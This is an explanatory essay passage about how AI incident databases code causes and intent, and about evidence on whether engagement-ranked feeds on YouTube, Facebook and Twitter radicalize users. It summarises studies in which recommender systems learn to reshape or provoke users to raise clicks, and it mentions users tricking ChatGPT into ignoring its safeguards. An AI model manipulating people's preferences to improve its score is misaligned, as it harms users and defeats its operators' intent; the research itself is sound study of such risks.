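The editors' descriptions give more detail about the mechanism of harm than the codes do. The RealPage description mentions landlords pooling private data, and in the Meta description, unnamed experts blame overreliance on AI moderation. The claim that records omit the mechanism is therefore wrong for the full entries, though closer to true for the codes alone.

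### Specification as a recorded cause

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page shows how annotators applied the early scheme to 100 incidents. Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently, and others reviewed the result. One field records which kinds of AI failure describe the incident, using CSET's categories of specification, robustness (which here includes problems caused by a system's inputs) and assurance. Annotators chose Specification for 45 incidents, Robustness for 35 and Assurance for 16, and they marked the cause as unknown or unclear for 22.

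Annotators assigned 118 codes to 100 incidents because they could choose more than one per incident. Specification was the most common cause, so incident records contain more than outcomes.

But the 45 incidents are not a count of side effects, because specification also covers reward hacking, as it did for Leike and colleagues, and, by CSET's definition, any other mismatch between what a system does and what its owner wanted. An annotator can mark an incident as a specification failure without identifying the objective or anything it left out.

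Of the five entries, CSET's annotators coded only Entry 89 for cause, and they chose Robustness and Assurance. Rudner and Toner, writing for the same centre, had used radicalizing feeds as an example of a specification problem. The annotators' codes are defensible, since the harm came partly from the videos extremists kept uploading and YouTube could not check everything its feed recommended. But they did not add Specification, although they could choose several codes.

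The code alone doesn't show the annotators' reason. The entry rests on a single Wired article, and they may have found too little in it about what the feed was maximizing. Or they may have thought that the feed behaved as YouTube intended and that the trouble lay elsewhere. If so, the case would also fail the 2016 definition, which requires a designer who did not want the harm. The annotators may also have overlooked the option, and CSET warns that mistakes happen despite the review.

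CSET's later scheme, CSETv1, focuses more on outcomes. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that CSET developed it mainly to identify whether an incident involved tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, or intangible harm, which often depends on social norms. Annotators had applied it to 214 incidents by 2024. The CSETv1 sections of the Christchurch and Gonzalez entries show only the incident number.

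### Intent codes

Intent matters because a side effect in the 2016 sense must be unwanted. The schemes define intent differently, and none of their definitions matches that requirement exactly.

In CSETv0, annotators chose "accident" when the harm arose from the system acting unexpectedly, and "deliberate or expected" when the system acted more or less as at least one party responsible for it expected. They marked 72 incidents as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected and 24 as unclear.

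Both definitions are about the system's behaviour, so the harm itself could still surprise everyone. For example, the earlier feed deprives a user of a night's sleep for one extra minute of viewing. The operator expects the feed to pick whatever holds people longest, and it does. A strict annotator would therefore have to mark the case "deliberate or expected", even if nobody at the company had ever thought about sleep. Under the 2016 paper's definition, the same case would be an accident.

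The MIT intent code comes closer to identifying side effects. It records whether the reports present the harm as "an expected or unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal", and the second option is nearly a definition of a side effect. The two YouTube entries are coded "unintentional", but so is the Meta entry, whose subdomain, lack of capability or robustness, implies that the system did its job badly. "Unintentional" therefore covers both a feed that works and a moderation system that makes mistakes, and a side-effect code would have to separate the two.

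RealPage is the only one of the five cases coded "Intentional". The code is a classifier's judgement of how the reports present the harm, and most of the 14 reports cover lawsuits or investigations accusing landlords and RealPage of colluding. Read literally, the code means that higher rents were an expected result of the software's purpose. If so, the case doesn't meet the requirement that the designer did not want the harm. The code can't settle this because it is based on one side's allegations, and the court record is better evidence.

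### Technical failures

The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) scheme focuses most on causes. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, designed it to identify what a system was for, how its makers built it, and what technical fault led to the harm. Annotators mark each answer as "known" (nearly certain) or "potential" (probable). They attach the supporting passage from the press report and can add a comment explaining their reasoning.

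Since reports seldom explain the fault, annotators infer it in steps:

1. They identify the system's goal from the report, such as translation or face recognition.
2. They look up earlier incidents with the same goal.
3. They use those incidents and their own technical knowledge to work out the likely methods.
4. They look up incidents that share those methods, and use them to work out the likely faults.

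Pittaras and McGregor give the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". The system's goal is translation. Earlier incidents with the same goal include gender bias in Google Translate and a Chinese app that produced a racial slur. Together with what specialists know about translation software, these incidents suggest that the cause was biased and limited training data.

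The method suits a mistranslation, where everyone agrees that the software got the phrase wrong, better than it suits a feed. An annotator would label a feed's goal "content recommendation" or "automated content curation", which appear on 16 and 15 incidents respectively on the scheme's page in the AI Incident Database, *GMF*. These labels describe the task but not the objective function, which might be clicks, minutes watched or predicted satisfaction, and a side effect depends on what the objective function leaves out. Pittaras and McGregor write that annotators nearly always know the system's goal, but they mean the task.

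The failure labels have a similar gap. The ones that annotators most often mark as known are these:

| Failure label | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 |
| Distributional bias | 39 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 |

The most common "potential" labels also include limited dataset, incomplete data attribute capture and underfitting (a model's failure to learn the pattern in its data). None of these eight labels means that the objective omitted something. "Incomplete data attribute capture" sounds closest, but its name refers to missing data. A feed could have complete data on users' sleep and still ignore it if the objective gave sleep no weight. "Unsafe exposure" would describe what a radicalizing feed does to its viewers, but not why.

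A rarer label may fill the gap. Pittaras and McGregor count specifications among the possible sources of technical failure and deliberately set no fixed list of labels, so any annotator could create one for an incomplete objective. But if nobody has used such a label on a feed incident, the next annotator won't find it when looking up earlier ones.

Entries 89 and 263 list GMF among the schemes applied to them, but their public pages show no GMF labels. The RealPage, Meta and Discord entries do not list GMF.

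It is also unclear whether annotators should use GMF on side effects at all. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge a tension between GMF, which was built to find technical faults, and a database that also includes harm "without technical failings", including malicious uses, such as deepfakes, and harms spread across a whole society. They say annotators need not apply GMF to such incidents. That limit is sensible, but it would exclude a feed that maximizes its objective and radicalizes some of its viewers.

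### Harm from systems that work

Hoffmann's report, which CSET published in October 2025, has a category for systems that cause harm while working properly. She derived six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database, then tested them on a random sample of 200.

| Mechanism | Meaning | One of Hoffmann's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | Online marketplaces that allegedly rigged search results to favour their own products |
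| AI misuse | A user turns the system to harm, against the developer's intentions | Trolls who reported TikTok creators en masse so that automated moderation removed their posts |
| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack changes what the system does | Users who tricked ChatGPT into ignoring its safeguards |
| AI failures | The system makes errors, breaks down or gives biased results | A program that wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones |
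| Failures of human oversight | People supervising the system don't catch its mistakes | Reviewers who upheld over half of the cheating flags after software marked 97% of test recordings as suspicious |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended, but its setting turns it harmful | A Starbucks scheduling program that left workers with unpredictable hours and pay |

Hoffmann describes integration harm as "an unintended side effect rather than a stated goal". The Starbucks program closely matches the 2016 definition. It allocated shifts by predicted customer traffic and prioritized the company's savings, without accounting for workers' need for steady hours. Hoffmann considers it unlikely that Starbucks meant to cause hardship.

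Hoffmann does not discuss the Christchurch, Cain, RealPage, Meta or Discord entries by name, but her examples suggest how she would classify them. A feed that radicalizes viewers resembles her Amazon example. Researchers auditing Amazon found that its search ranked products promoting vaccine misinformation above accurate ones, and that its recommendations showed more such products to people who had already viewed some. She classes this as integration harm because the programs were doing their normal job of promoting popular and relevant products. The Meta and Discord bans look like AI failures, though some wrongful removals would count as misuse, as when the TikTok trolls exploited a system that removed posts after enough complaints.

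RealPage could be classified as integration harm if, like the Starbucks program, it served its customer and neglected everyone else, or as harm by design if it resembles the rigged marketplaces. Hoffmann puts those marketplaces under harm by design because the companies allegedly set out to gain at their competitors' expense. She says borderline cases are hard to judge without knowing how a company made its decisions, and that intent is a spectrum that includes negligence and reckless disregard. Her rule is to treat a borderline harm as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. With little evidence of intent, RealPage would therefore be integration harm, but an internal memo showing intent could move it to harm by design even if the software were the same.

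Integration harm is still broader than a side effect. Hoffmann also includes ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire and alerts the police. In Chicago it led to about 70 dispatches a day, which left fewer officers free for emergency calls and slowed their responses. This harm would have happened whatever the detector's training objective was. Hoffmann places the cause in the mismatch between a system and its setting, while the 2016 paper places it in the objective. Researchers can't use a category that includes both Starbucks and ShotSpotter to identify which incidents a better objective could have prevented.

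AI failures were the most common mechanism in the random sample, accounting for 89 of 200 incidents. Hoffmann thinks integration harm may be underrepresented because journalists prefer more spectacular stories.

### The OECD monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It uses language models to classify incidents, whereas people classified the early CSET entries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, models first pick out incidents from a feed of world news. Another model then writes a title and summary and assigns most of the codes, using the top three articles on each event. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

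The OECD defines an incident as harm that results from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, so a system that works properly can still cause one. Entries in its database have codes for the harm and the system's task, but not for whether the harm came from development, use or malfunction. Any cause appears only in free text, either in the summary or in a short generated paragraph on why the event counts as an incident.

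| OECD entry | Harm types | System task | Cause in the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI-Driven Rent Price Fixing Sparks DOJ Lawsuit Against Major Landlords* (2025) | Economic/property, public interest, reputational | Recommenders, goal-driven organisation, forecasting | Deployment and misuse |
| *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025) | Psychological, economic/property, reputational, human or fundamental rights | Object detection, anomaly detection, other | Malfunction or erroneous outputs |
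| *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026) | Psychological | Object detection | Malfunction |

The claim that databases record only outcomes is truer of these coded fields than of the AI Incident Database. Even the outcomes are coded inconsistently. Both Meta's and Discord's users lost their accounts, but Meta's entry has four types of harm and Discord's has one. The code closest to an objective is "Goal-driven organisation" in the rent entry, which doesn't specify the goal.

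The OECD and the AI Incident Database also explain the Discord bans differently. The OECD attributes them to the AI confusing grid-like pictures with illegal content. The AI Incident Database relays Discord's account, in which a bug turned temporary restrictions into bans and stopped the company's systems from automatically restoring accounts it had cleared. Both could be true, since the image classifier and the software that acted on its results could each have failed.

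The nearest OECD entries to the Christchurch and Cain cases concern other complaints about YouTube. In *YouTube Settles Lawsuit Over AI-Driven Social Media Harm to Minors* (2026), the OECD describes YouTube's recommendations, autoplay and endless scrolling as "designed to maximize user engagement". This matches the first item on the 2016 checklist, an objective that somebody specified, but it appears in free text, which a search by code would not find. The summary of *YouTube's AI Algorithm Promotes Banned Andrew Tate Content to Teen Users* (2023) instead attributes teenagers' exposure to harmful videos to "the algorithm's failure", treating the recommender as broken rather than as doing what its makers built it to do.

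### What reporters and coders can see

Pittaras and McGregor write that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of AI incidents. When they tested GMF on 41 incidents, annotators marked slightly more than half of their labels as only "potential".

Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable from facts that are unattainable. A feed's ranking formula is usually unavailable, since the company has it and reporters don't. Other facts are unattainable, for instance because the company never kept the logs or later changed the system. Hoffmann recommends compulsory reporting, which would help with the unavailable facts, but Paeth and colleagues expect gaps even then.

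The radicalization entries have especially few sources, with only one article each for Christchurch and Cain. The Wired article on Christchurch begins by blaming YouTube, Facebook and other platforms, but the entry names only YouTube. The AI Incident Database's entry on Cain relies on a New York Times article, which reports that YouTube's recommendation algorithm accounts for more than 70 percent of the time people spend on the site. The article also says that many causes of young men's radicalization have nothing to do with social media, but none of the codes on Cain's entry record this.

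Harm from recommendation feeds is also hard to list as separate events. Paeth and colleagues use these systems as an example of harm that may be visible only across thousands of people. In one incident, YouTube allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to the users who most doubted the election result. Paeth and colleagues find it unclear whether any single viewer was harmed, but they see a danger to society if polarization is itself a harm. The database includes such cases, though Paeth and colleagues say they are among the hardest to analyse and compare.

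Incidents are also hard to count. The OECD adds articles to an event for only four days, and it warns that the monitor will probably treat later ones as a separate event. This may be why the rent litigation has at least two OECD entries, the January 2025 one and *RealPage's AI Rent-Pricing Algorithm Triggers Antitrust Lawsuits and Legal Pushback* (2025), from April. Wrongful bans at Meta also have at least two, the entry in the table and *Instagram AI Moderation Triggers Mass Account Bans and User Outcry* (2025), which appeared two months earlier. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, files 14 reports on RealPage under one incident number. Anyone who recoded both collections and counted the side effects would therefore get different totals for the same events.

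An annotator who had the ranking formula would still have to decide whether the system caused the harm. Paeth and colleagues point out that this means judging whether the harm would have happened without the system, which may be impossible to know. For Cain, an annotator would need to know what he would have watched and come to believe if YouTube had ranked its videos differently.

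## Engagement ranking and radicalization

Whether YouTube's recommendations changed Caleb Cain depends on what the ranking rewarded and what he would have watched under a different ranking. Researchers can partly answer both questions, but mostly for different platforms. The best-documented ranking formulas are from Facebook and Twitter (now X), while most radicalization studies examine YouTube.

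### How a feed ranks posts

Twitter published much of its recommendation code in 2023. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023) reproduces the company's description of the system, which has three stages. The software first fetches promising posts from several sources, a step called candidate sourcing. A machine-learning model then ranks them. Finally, filters remove posts such as those from accounts the user has blocked and those the user has already seen. When the pool of posts is very large, a model that needs less computation may narrow it down before the main model runs. X's public code repository, *the algorithm*, includes a "light ranker" of this kind for choosing notifications.

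In the ranking stage, the model estimates how likely one user is to take each of several actions on one post. Engineers give every action a weight, and the software adds up the products:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Posts with the highest scores go to the top. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) explain in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's formula in April 2023 covered ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, watching a video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. According to Social Media Today, a trade publication that took the weights from X's documentation, a reply counts 13.5, a reply that the post's author then engages with counts 75, and opening the conversation and staying for two minutes counts 10. A like counted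 half as much as a retweet, according to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University.

The formula also includes signs of annoyance. An analysis from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University found that the predicted chance of negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested in this tweet", had a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by giving such feedback. X has since expanded the list of predictions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's reading of the newer code, counts about sixty, including muting, blocking, reporting and the number of seconds a user will spend looking. *X Algorithm Playbook*, another outside reading, describes the same weighted sum but doesn't give the values of the weights. None of the terms in these accounts estimates how a post affects its reader's beliefs.

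The software records how users respond to the posts in their feeds, and later versions of the model train on those records. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, point out that this creates a feedback loop, because earlier recommendations shaped the behaviour the model learns from. Earlier research found that the loop can make users behave more alike.

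The ranking system therefore has two objectives. The model is trained to predict actions accurately, and it may do that very well. People choose the weights, which reflect what the company wants from the predictions. If the weights are bad, better predictions make the feed better at serving the wrong posts. This is how harm can occur even with "perfect learning" in the 2016 account.

### Facebook's 2018 weights

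In January 2018, Facebook began to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, announced that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to interact with their friends about and show them higher. He presented this as part of bringing people closer together.

Leaked documents later revealed how Facebook weighted different kinds of engagement when ranking posts. As of January 2018, a like earned a post 1 point, a reshare 5, and a written comment between 15 and 30, according to the newsletter summary *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that Facebook gave an emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times the value of a like.

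To see what such weights do, suppose a user's feed has room for either a friend's holiday photo or a post meant to start an argument about immigration.

| Action | Points | Chance for the photo | Chance for the fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Angry reaction | 5 | 0% | 6% |
| Comment | 15 | 1% | 3% |
| Reshare | 5 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Expected score | | 0.375 | 0.90 |

The user is four times as likely to like the photo, but the fight scores more than twice as high. If angry reactions were worth zero points, the fight's score would fall only to 0.60 and it would still rank above the photo, because most of its points come from comments. The photo would rank higher only if a comment were also worth less than 3.75 points. By September 2020, Facebook had cut emoji reactions to between 0 and 2 points, but that change alone would not alter the order in this example.

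Facebook staff put together the first version of these weights in just over a month, according to an internal note of December 21, 2017, reported by CNN. The note's writer recalled the question of how to use "rigorous research and science" to decide how much a like should count relative to a comment. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that the change was not a "sea change", since the company already considered likes, comments and shares, and that it had done significant research and tested several versions. Both accounts may be accurate, but neither includes evidence that anyone measured how writing a comment affected the commenter.

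### Radicalization as a by-product or a means

A formula like this could push people toward extremism as a by-product. Extreme posts get many comments or hold people's attention, so the feed shows them, and some viewers come to believe what they see. The feed's score would be the same if the viewers kept their old opinions. Item B in the earlier watch-time example made the user lose sleep, also as a by-product.

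Radicalization could also be a means of increasing engagement. A person with strong, narrow tastes may be easier to predict than one with mixed tastes, or may click more often. A system that takes later clicks into account could then gain by making its users more extreme, even if it loses some clicks at first. Two groups of researchers have modeled how this could happen.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, start with a recommender whose designers judge it by how well it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. They regard changing the users as a form of cheating, since the system changes the task instead of solving it. They call an incentive hidden when it exists but the system does not act on it, usually because of how its designers train it. They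 ask what makes a system start acting on a hidden incentive.

In one of their tests, a program must guess two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round, so a bad guess now makes the next round easier. Ordinary learning programs, which adjust themselves after each round to reduce that round's error, did not learn to exploit this. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies of a program learn side by side. At intervals, copies of the best 20 percent replace the worst 20 percent. Large populations often learned to guess badly in the current round to make the next one easier. The researchers had not changed the measure of success, but the selection step favoured programs that had happened to make their own future rounds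 easier.

They then built a toy news recommender with several types of user. When the program shows a user an article at the top, that user's type becomes more interested in the topic, and its loyalty to the service rises or falls depending on how much it cares about the article. In 20 runs of each kind, programs with population-based training became accurate sooner than ordinary ones, and they changed both the users' interests and the mix of users faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type after a few hundred steps. The extra shift appeared only among programs that predicted more than 60 percent of clicks correctly.

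Krueger and colleagues stress that the users' tastes change "by construction", so the experiment shows that the training method can increase the change but cannot show that news feeds change people. They tried rotating the programs among separate copies of the environment so that none could benefit from the users it had changed. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the recommender.

A/B tests are a plausible industry counterpart to the selection step. Milli and colleagues note that platforms use these tests, which show different versions of the ranking to different groups of users, to find the version that best retains users. A company that keeps the winner after several weeks is selecting over a longer period than the model's predictions cover. Engineers could then end up choosing a version that changes people in profitable ways, even though the model predicts only the next action.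 This is an inference from the toy experiments, and neither paper tested it on a platform.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans study recommenders that plan ahead. Their program uses reinforcement learning to choose 30 political posts in sequence for a simulated user. Each post comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the program earns a point for each click. A "strong left" user begins with a 40 percent chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance of clicking each of the other two kinds. The simulation includes a rule that seeing posts from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a 75 percent chance.

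If the program shows this user 30 left-wing posts and his tastes don't change, the expected number of clicks is 12. Suppose it first shows him eight right-wing posts, and these are enough to push his tastes to the limit. The expected number of clicks is then 0.8 from those eight posts and 16.5 from the remaining 22, or 17.3 in all, so irritating him first produces more clicks.

The trained program's strategy was roughly to spend the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on, much of the second quarter showing them content from the opposing side, and the second half showing them content from their own. It used this tactic on left-wing and right-wing users but not on centrists, for whom it had no effect. The same pattern appeared with types of user not included in training. Kasirzadeh and Evans define a program as exploiting user tampering if, in some situation, it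 recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend had recommendations never affected preferences.

A much cruder program, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source, earned about as many clicks as Kasirzadeh and Evans's program. They find this worrying because their program kept converging on the manipulative strategy although a less manipulative one was nearly as good. But it also means that manipulation added few clicks, so a company that compared the two would have no strong commercial reason to prefer the manipulative version.

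The simulation trains on only five kinds of user, and its polarizing effect is an assumption that Kasirzadeh and Evans call greatly simplified. They say the simulation is less useful for understanding how tampering would appear on a real platform. This strategy would be visible, since a left-wing user would see mostly right-wing posts for a while before the feed settled down. Audits of YouTube have mostly found that partisans get videos from their own side, which is evidence against this particular tactic, though a feed might still gain engagement by changing its users in other ways.

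### Who reaches extremist videos

*Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) screened 1,187 studies of YouTube's recommendations and problematic content, which includes extremism, conspiracy theories, false medical claims and videos unsafe for children. It included 23 of them. Fourteen implicated the recommender, seven had mixed results and two did not implicate it, but only four of the 23 built up a viewing history to account for personalization. Yesilada and Lewandowsky warn that the studies' models may not match how the recommender works. They also point out that studies of "radicalising content" examine whether users see increasingly extreme videos, and do not show that the users become more extreme.

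In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon and colleagues used sock puppets (automated accounts with artificial viewing histories) to follow trails of recommendations, rating videos from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right). The average rating along the trail rose from +0.77 to +0.79 for accounts trained on very right-wing videos and moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left-wing accounts. The recommendations were thus very partisan from the start but hardly became more so. Problematic channels never accounted for more than 2.5 percent of recommendations, though about a third of the accounts encountered at least one.

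In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) followed real people rather than sock puppets, which do whatever the researcher programs them to do. They paid 1,181 Americans to install a browser extension that recorded the YouTube videos each person watched and was recommended between July and December 2020. They used expert lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as white supremacist ones, and "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as marginalized ones.

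About 15 percent of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6 percent watched one from an extremist channel. Just 0.6 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels. People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7 percent of the views. About half of the views of alternative and extremist videos came directly from another website, such as a search engine or a social network.

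Chen and colleagues also defined a "rabbit hole" as an event that meets four conditions, and counted how many events remained as they added each condition.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video was of a more extreme type than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
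| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1 percent of participants went through such a sequence and ended at an extremist channel. That is roughly a dozen people, so the estimate is uncertain. But YouTube has more than 250 million active users in the United States, and if the sample represented them, 1 percent would be about 2.5 million people in five months. Chen and colleagues also note that even low rates can do damage across a huge user base, and they treat their figures as a lower bound.

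People who watched extremist channels had often held hostile views beforehand. Among the 851 participants with survey answers from 2018, those with the most hostile views of women were expected to watch 51 minutes a week of extremist channels in 2020, against 0.08 minutes for the least hostile. The viewing in late 2020 is therefore unlikely to have created these attitudes, but the survey does not show where they came from. Chen and colleagues allow that susceptible people may have been radicalized before 2019, when YouTube changed its recommendations to spread less "borderline" content.

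### The recommender compared with the user

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to estimate what people would have watched without the recommendations, which neither sock puppets nor browsing records can show. They chose 125 viewing histories, each 120 videos long, from a large panel of American desktop users. Most of these histories were heavy on far-right videos. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the user's next 60 videos. The other three followed the recommender, one choosing the top suggestion beside the video, one a random suggestion from the same list, and one a random suggestion from the homepage.

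On average, the bots that followed the recommender watched less partisan videos than the real user had. The gap was widest for users who watched the most far-right content and small for centrist users. The result held for heavy viewers of far-left videos and for bots that subscribed to the user's favourite channels. In a separate experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to the history of a moderate user. Far-right videos nearly disappeared from the sidebar suggestions within about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

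Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that the recommender plays, "if anything, a moderating role", but this conclusion is narrower than it sounds. They define a user's "preference" as the gap in partisanship between what the user watched and what a bot following the recommender watched. YouTube had probably suggested some of the videos the user watched, so the gap does not isolate tastes formed without recommendations. The experiment can show that a heavy viewer of far-right videos now watches more partisan videos than the recommender would lead them to, but not how they became a heavy viewer. A bot also has no opinions to change, so the design cannot detect the kind of gradual influence that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate.

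Hosseinmardi and colleagues list other limits. They compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The viewing histories cover only desktop computers, and the researchers rated whole channels instead of single videos. They ran their bots in early 2023 and write that, to their knowledge, it is impossible to recreate YouTube as it worked before 2019.

Milli and colleagues used a different comparison on Twitter and got a less reassuring result. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in mixed order. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses.

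| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest-first, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about his own side after reading | +0.08 |

Users also did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking picked for them, which weakens the defence that the feed simply gives people what they want. Yet Twitter's own randomized experiments had found that the ranked feed makes people spend more time on the platform than the newest-first feed does. Users' behaviour therefore differs from their considered opinions, and the ranking formula takes only their behaviour into account.

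Milli and colleagues also assembled a hypothetical feed from the tweets that users said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but it may have reinforced opinions the users already held. Ranking by a better proxy for what users value could therefore reduce one political harm and worsen another.

The YouTube and Twitter results are compatible because they use different baselines. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compare YouTube's recommender with what committed viewers watch, while Milli and colleagues compare Twitter's ranking with the newest posts from accounts the user follows. A feed can be milder than what its most extreme users watch and still angrier than a chronological feed of the accounts they follow. The 2016 definition doesn't specify which baseline to use, and whether a feed did harm depends on that choice.

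### Attitudes

Seeing hostile posts doesn't necessarily lead people to hold more extreme views a month later. Liu and colleagues tested the short-term effect of recommendations on people's views in four experiments with 8,883 participants. They copied YouTube's interface and used its real recommendation network for videos about gun control and the minimum wage. After an opening video, participants chose from four suggestions at a time and watched up to five videos. For some participants, three of the four suggestions shared the slant of the last video, while others got an even split. In the fourth experiment, participants watched sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became steadily more extreme.

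The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but did not substantially change their political attitudes. The opening video alone did shift the views of moderates, so the surveys could detect some change. The slanted system was also more partisan than YouTube's own, which partly answers the objection that YouTube had already fixed the problem by the time of the study.

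A session lasts 15 to 30 minutes, however, and radicalization in accounts such as Cain's took far longer. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects of long exposure or effects on small vulnerable groups. The effects on small groups matter most here, because if a feed radicalizes one viewer in a thousand, an experiment with 9,000 people would contain about nine such viewers, too few to show up in the average. The study's results are good evidence against the idea that recommendations radicalize the public at large.

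In longer experiments around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave some consenting users of both platforms a newest-first feed for three months. A separate experiment reduced how much some Facebook users saw from like-minded sources. Neither change measurably reduced polarization. Liu and colleagues cite some of this work among the well-powered experiments that found no effect, and note that personalization explains part, but not most, of the like-minded content that people see on Facebook.

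These experiments cannot settle the question either. Participants had used ranked feeds for years, so the trials tested whether removing the ranking for three months reversed any of its effects, not whether it had caused any. The experiments also changed only some users' feeds. If ranking leads newspapers and politicians to publish angrier material, people with newest-first feeds see that material too, and a comparison between the two groups misses the effect. Facebook's internal documents describe this kind of effect.

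Yesilada and Lewandowsky cite one experiment that did find a change in attitudes. People who deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections became less polarized and knew less about the news. But deactivation removes friends, groups, advertisements and news along with the ranking, so the experiment cannot show which of these caused the changes.

A survey of white Americans, *Predictors and prevalence of support for white nationalism in the United States*, found no relationship between using social media and supporting white nationalism. It estimated that 4.9 percent of non-Hispanic white adults were supporters, and that people who socialized largely online were more likely to be. That could be because socializing online changes people's views, or because people with such views find company more easily online.

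### Violence

The evidence is even weaker for violence. Yesilada and Lewandowsky mention Buckley Wolfe, a Seattle man who killed his brother with a sword because he believed his brother was a lizard in disguise. A journalist found that the videos Wolfe liked on YouTube had moved from martial arts and fitness to conspiracy theories and the far right. Yesilada and Lewandowsky call such stories anecdotal, and mental illness may have drawn Wolfe to those videos. The Christchurch attack is better documented, but we can't tell from a single case what the attacker would have done with a different feed.

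The best statistical evidence they cite is Müller and Schwarz's study of Germany, which found that anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook predicted crimes against refugees, and that such crimes fell in places where Facebook or the internet went down. The outage result makes it harder to argue that the posts merely reflected hostility already present in those towns. But like the deactivation study, this study concerns access to Facebook as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. Hateful posts can also spread through a group whose members read everything in chronological order.

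The evidence is strongest for effects on what people see. Engagement ranking shows people angrier and more hostile political posts than a newest-first feed does, and recommendations sometimes lead people to extremist channels they had not sought out. There is some evidence that ranking has an immediate effect on how people feel about their political opponents, but no comparable evidence that it makes ordinary users hold lasting extremist beliefs. The evidence on violence doesn't separate the effect of ranking from other causes.

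### What the companies knew

Facebook learned of problems with its 2018 weights within the year. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), reporters for The Wall Street Journal, describe an email that BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, sent to a senior Facebook official that autumn. He wrote that the most divisive material was going viral, which gave publishers an incentive to make more of it. His example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He said posts about self-care and animals struggled to get through, and he blamed the new formula. Peretti had a commercial interest in the outcome, but his complaint is consistent with the weight Facebook gave to comments, since arguments produce many of them.

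Facebook's staff reached similar conclusions. The News Media Alliance, a publishers' trade body, quotes internal memos that found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent among re-shares". Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, a summary of the Journal's reporting, reports that company researchers wrote in 2019 that political parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India said the change had "forced them to skew negative" to get engagement. According to the Journal, Mark Zuckerberg also resisted some of the proposed fixes because he feared they would reduce engagement. The headline uses "side effects" in nearly the 2016 sense, but that sense covers harms the designer overlooks, whereas Zuckerberg reportedly knew of the damage and weighed it against engagement.

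The company disputed this account. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that ranking changes were not to blame for the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades, and Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* covered the same defence. The documents don't quite contain the charge he was answering. Even if polarization started long before Facebook, a formula can still reward politicians for adding to it. By 2020 the company had reduced the weight of emoji reactions, and as of that spring it may also have given less weight to the likely shares and comments on health and civic posts.

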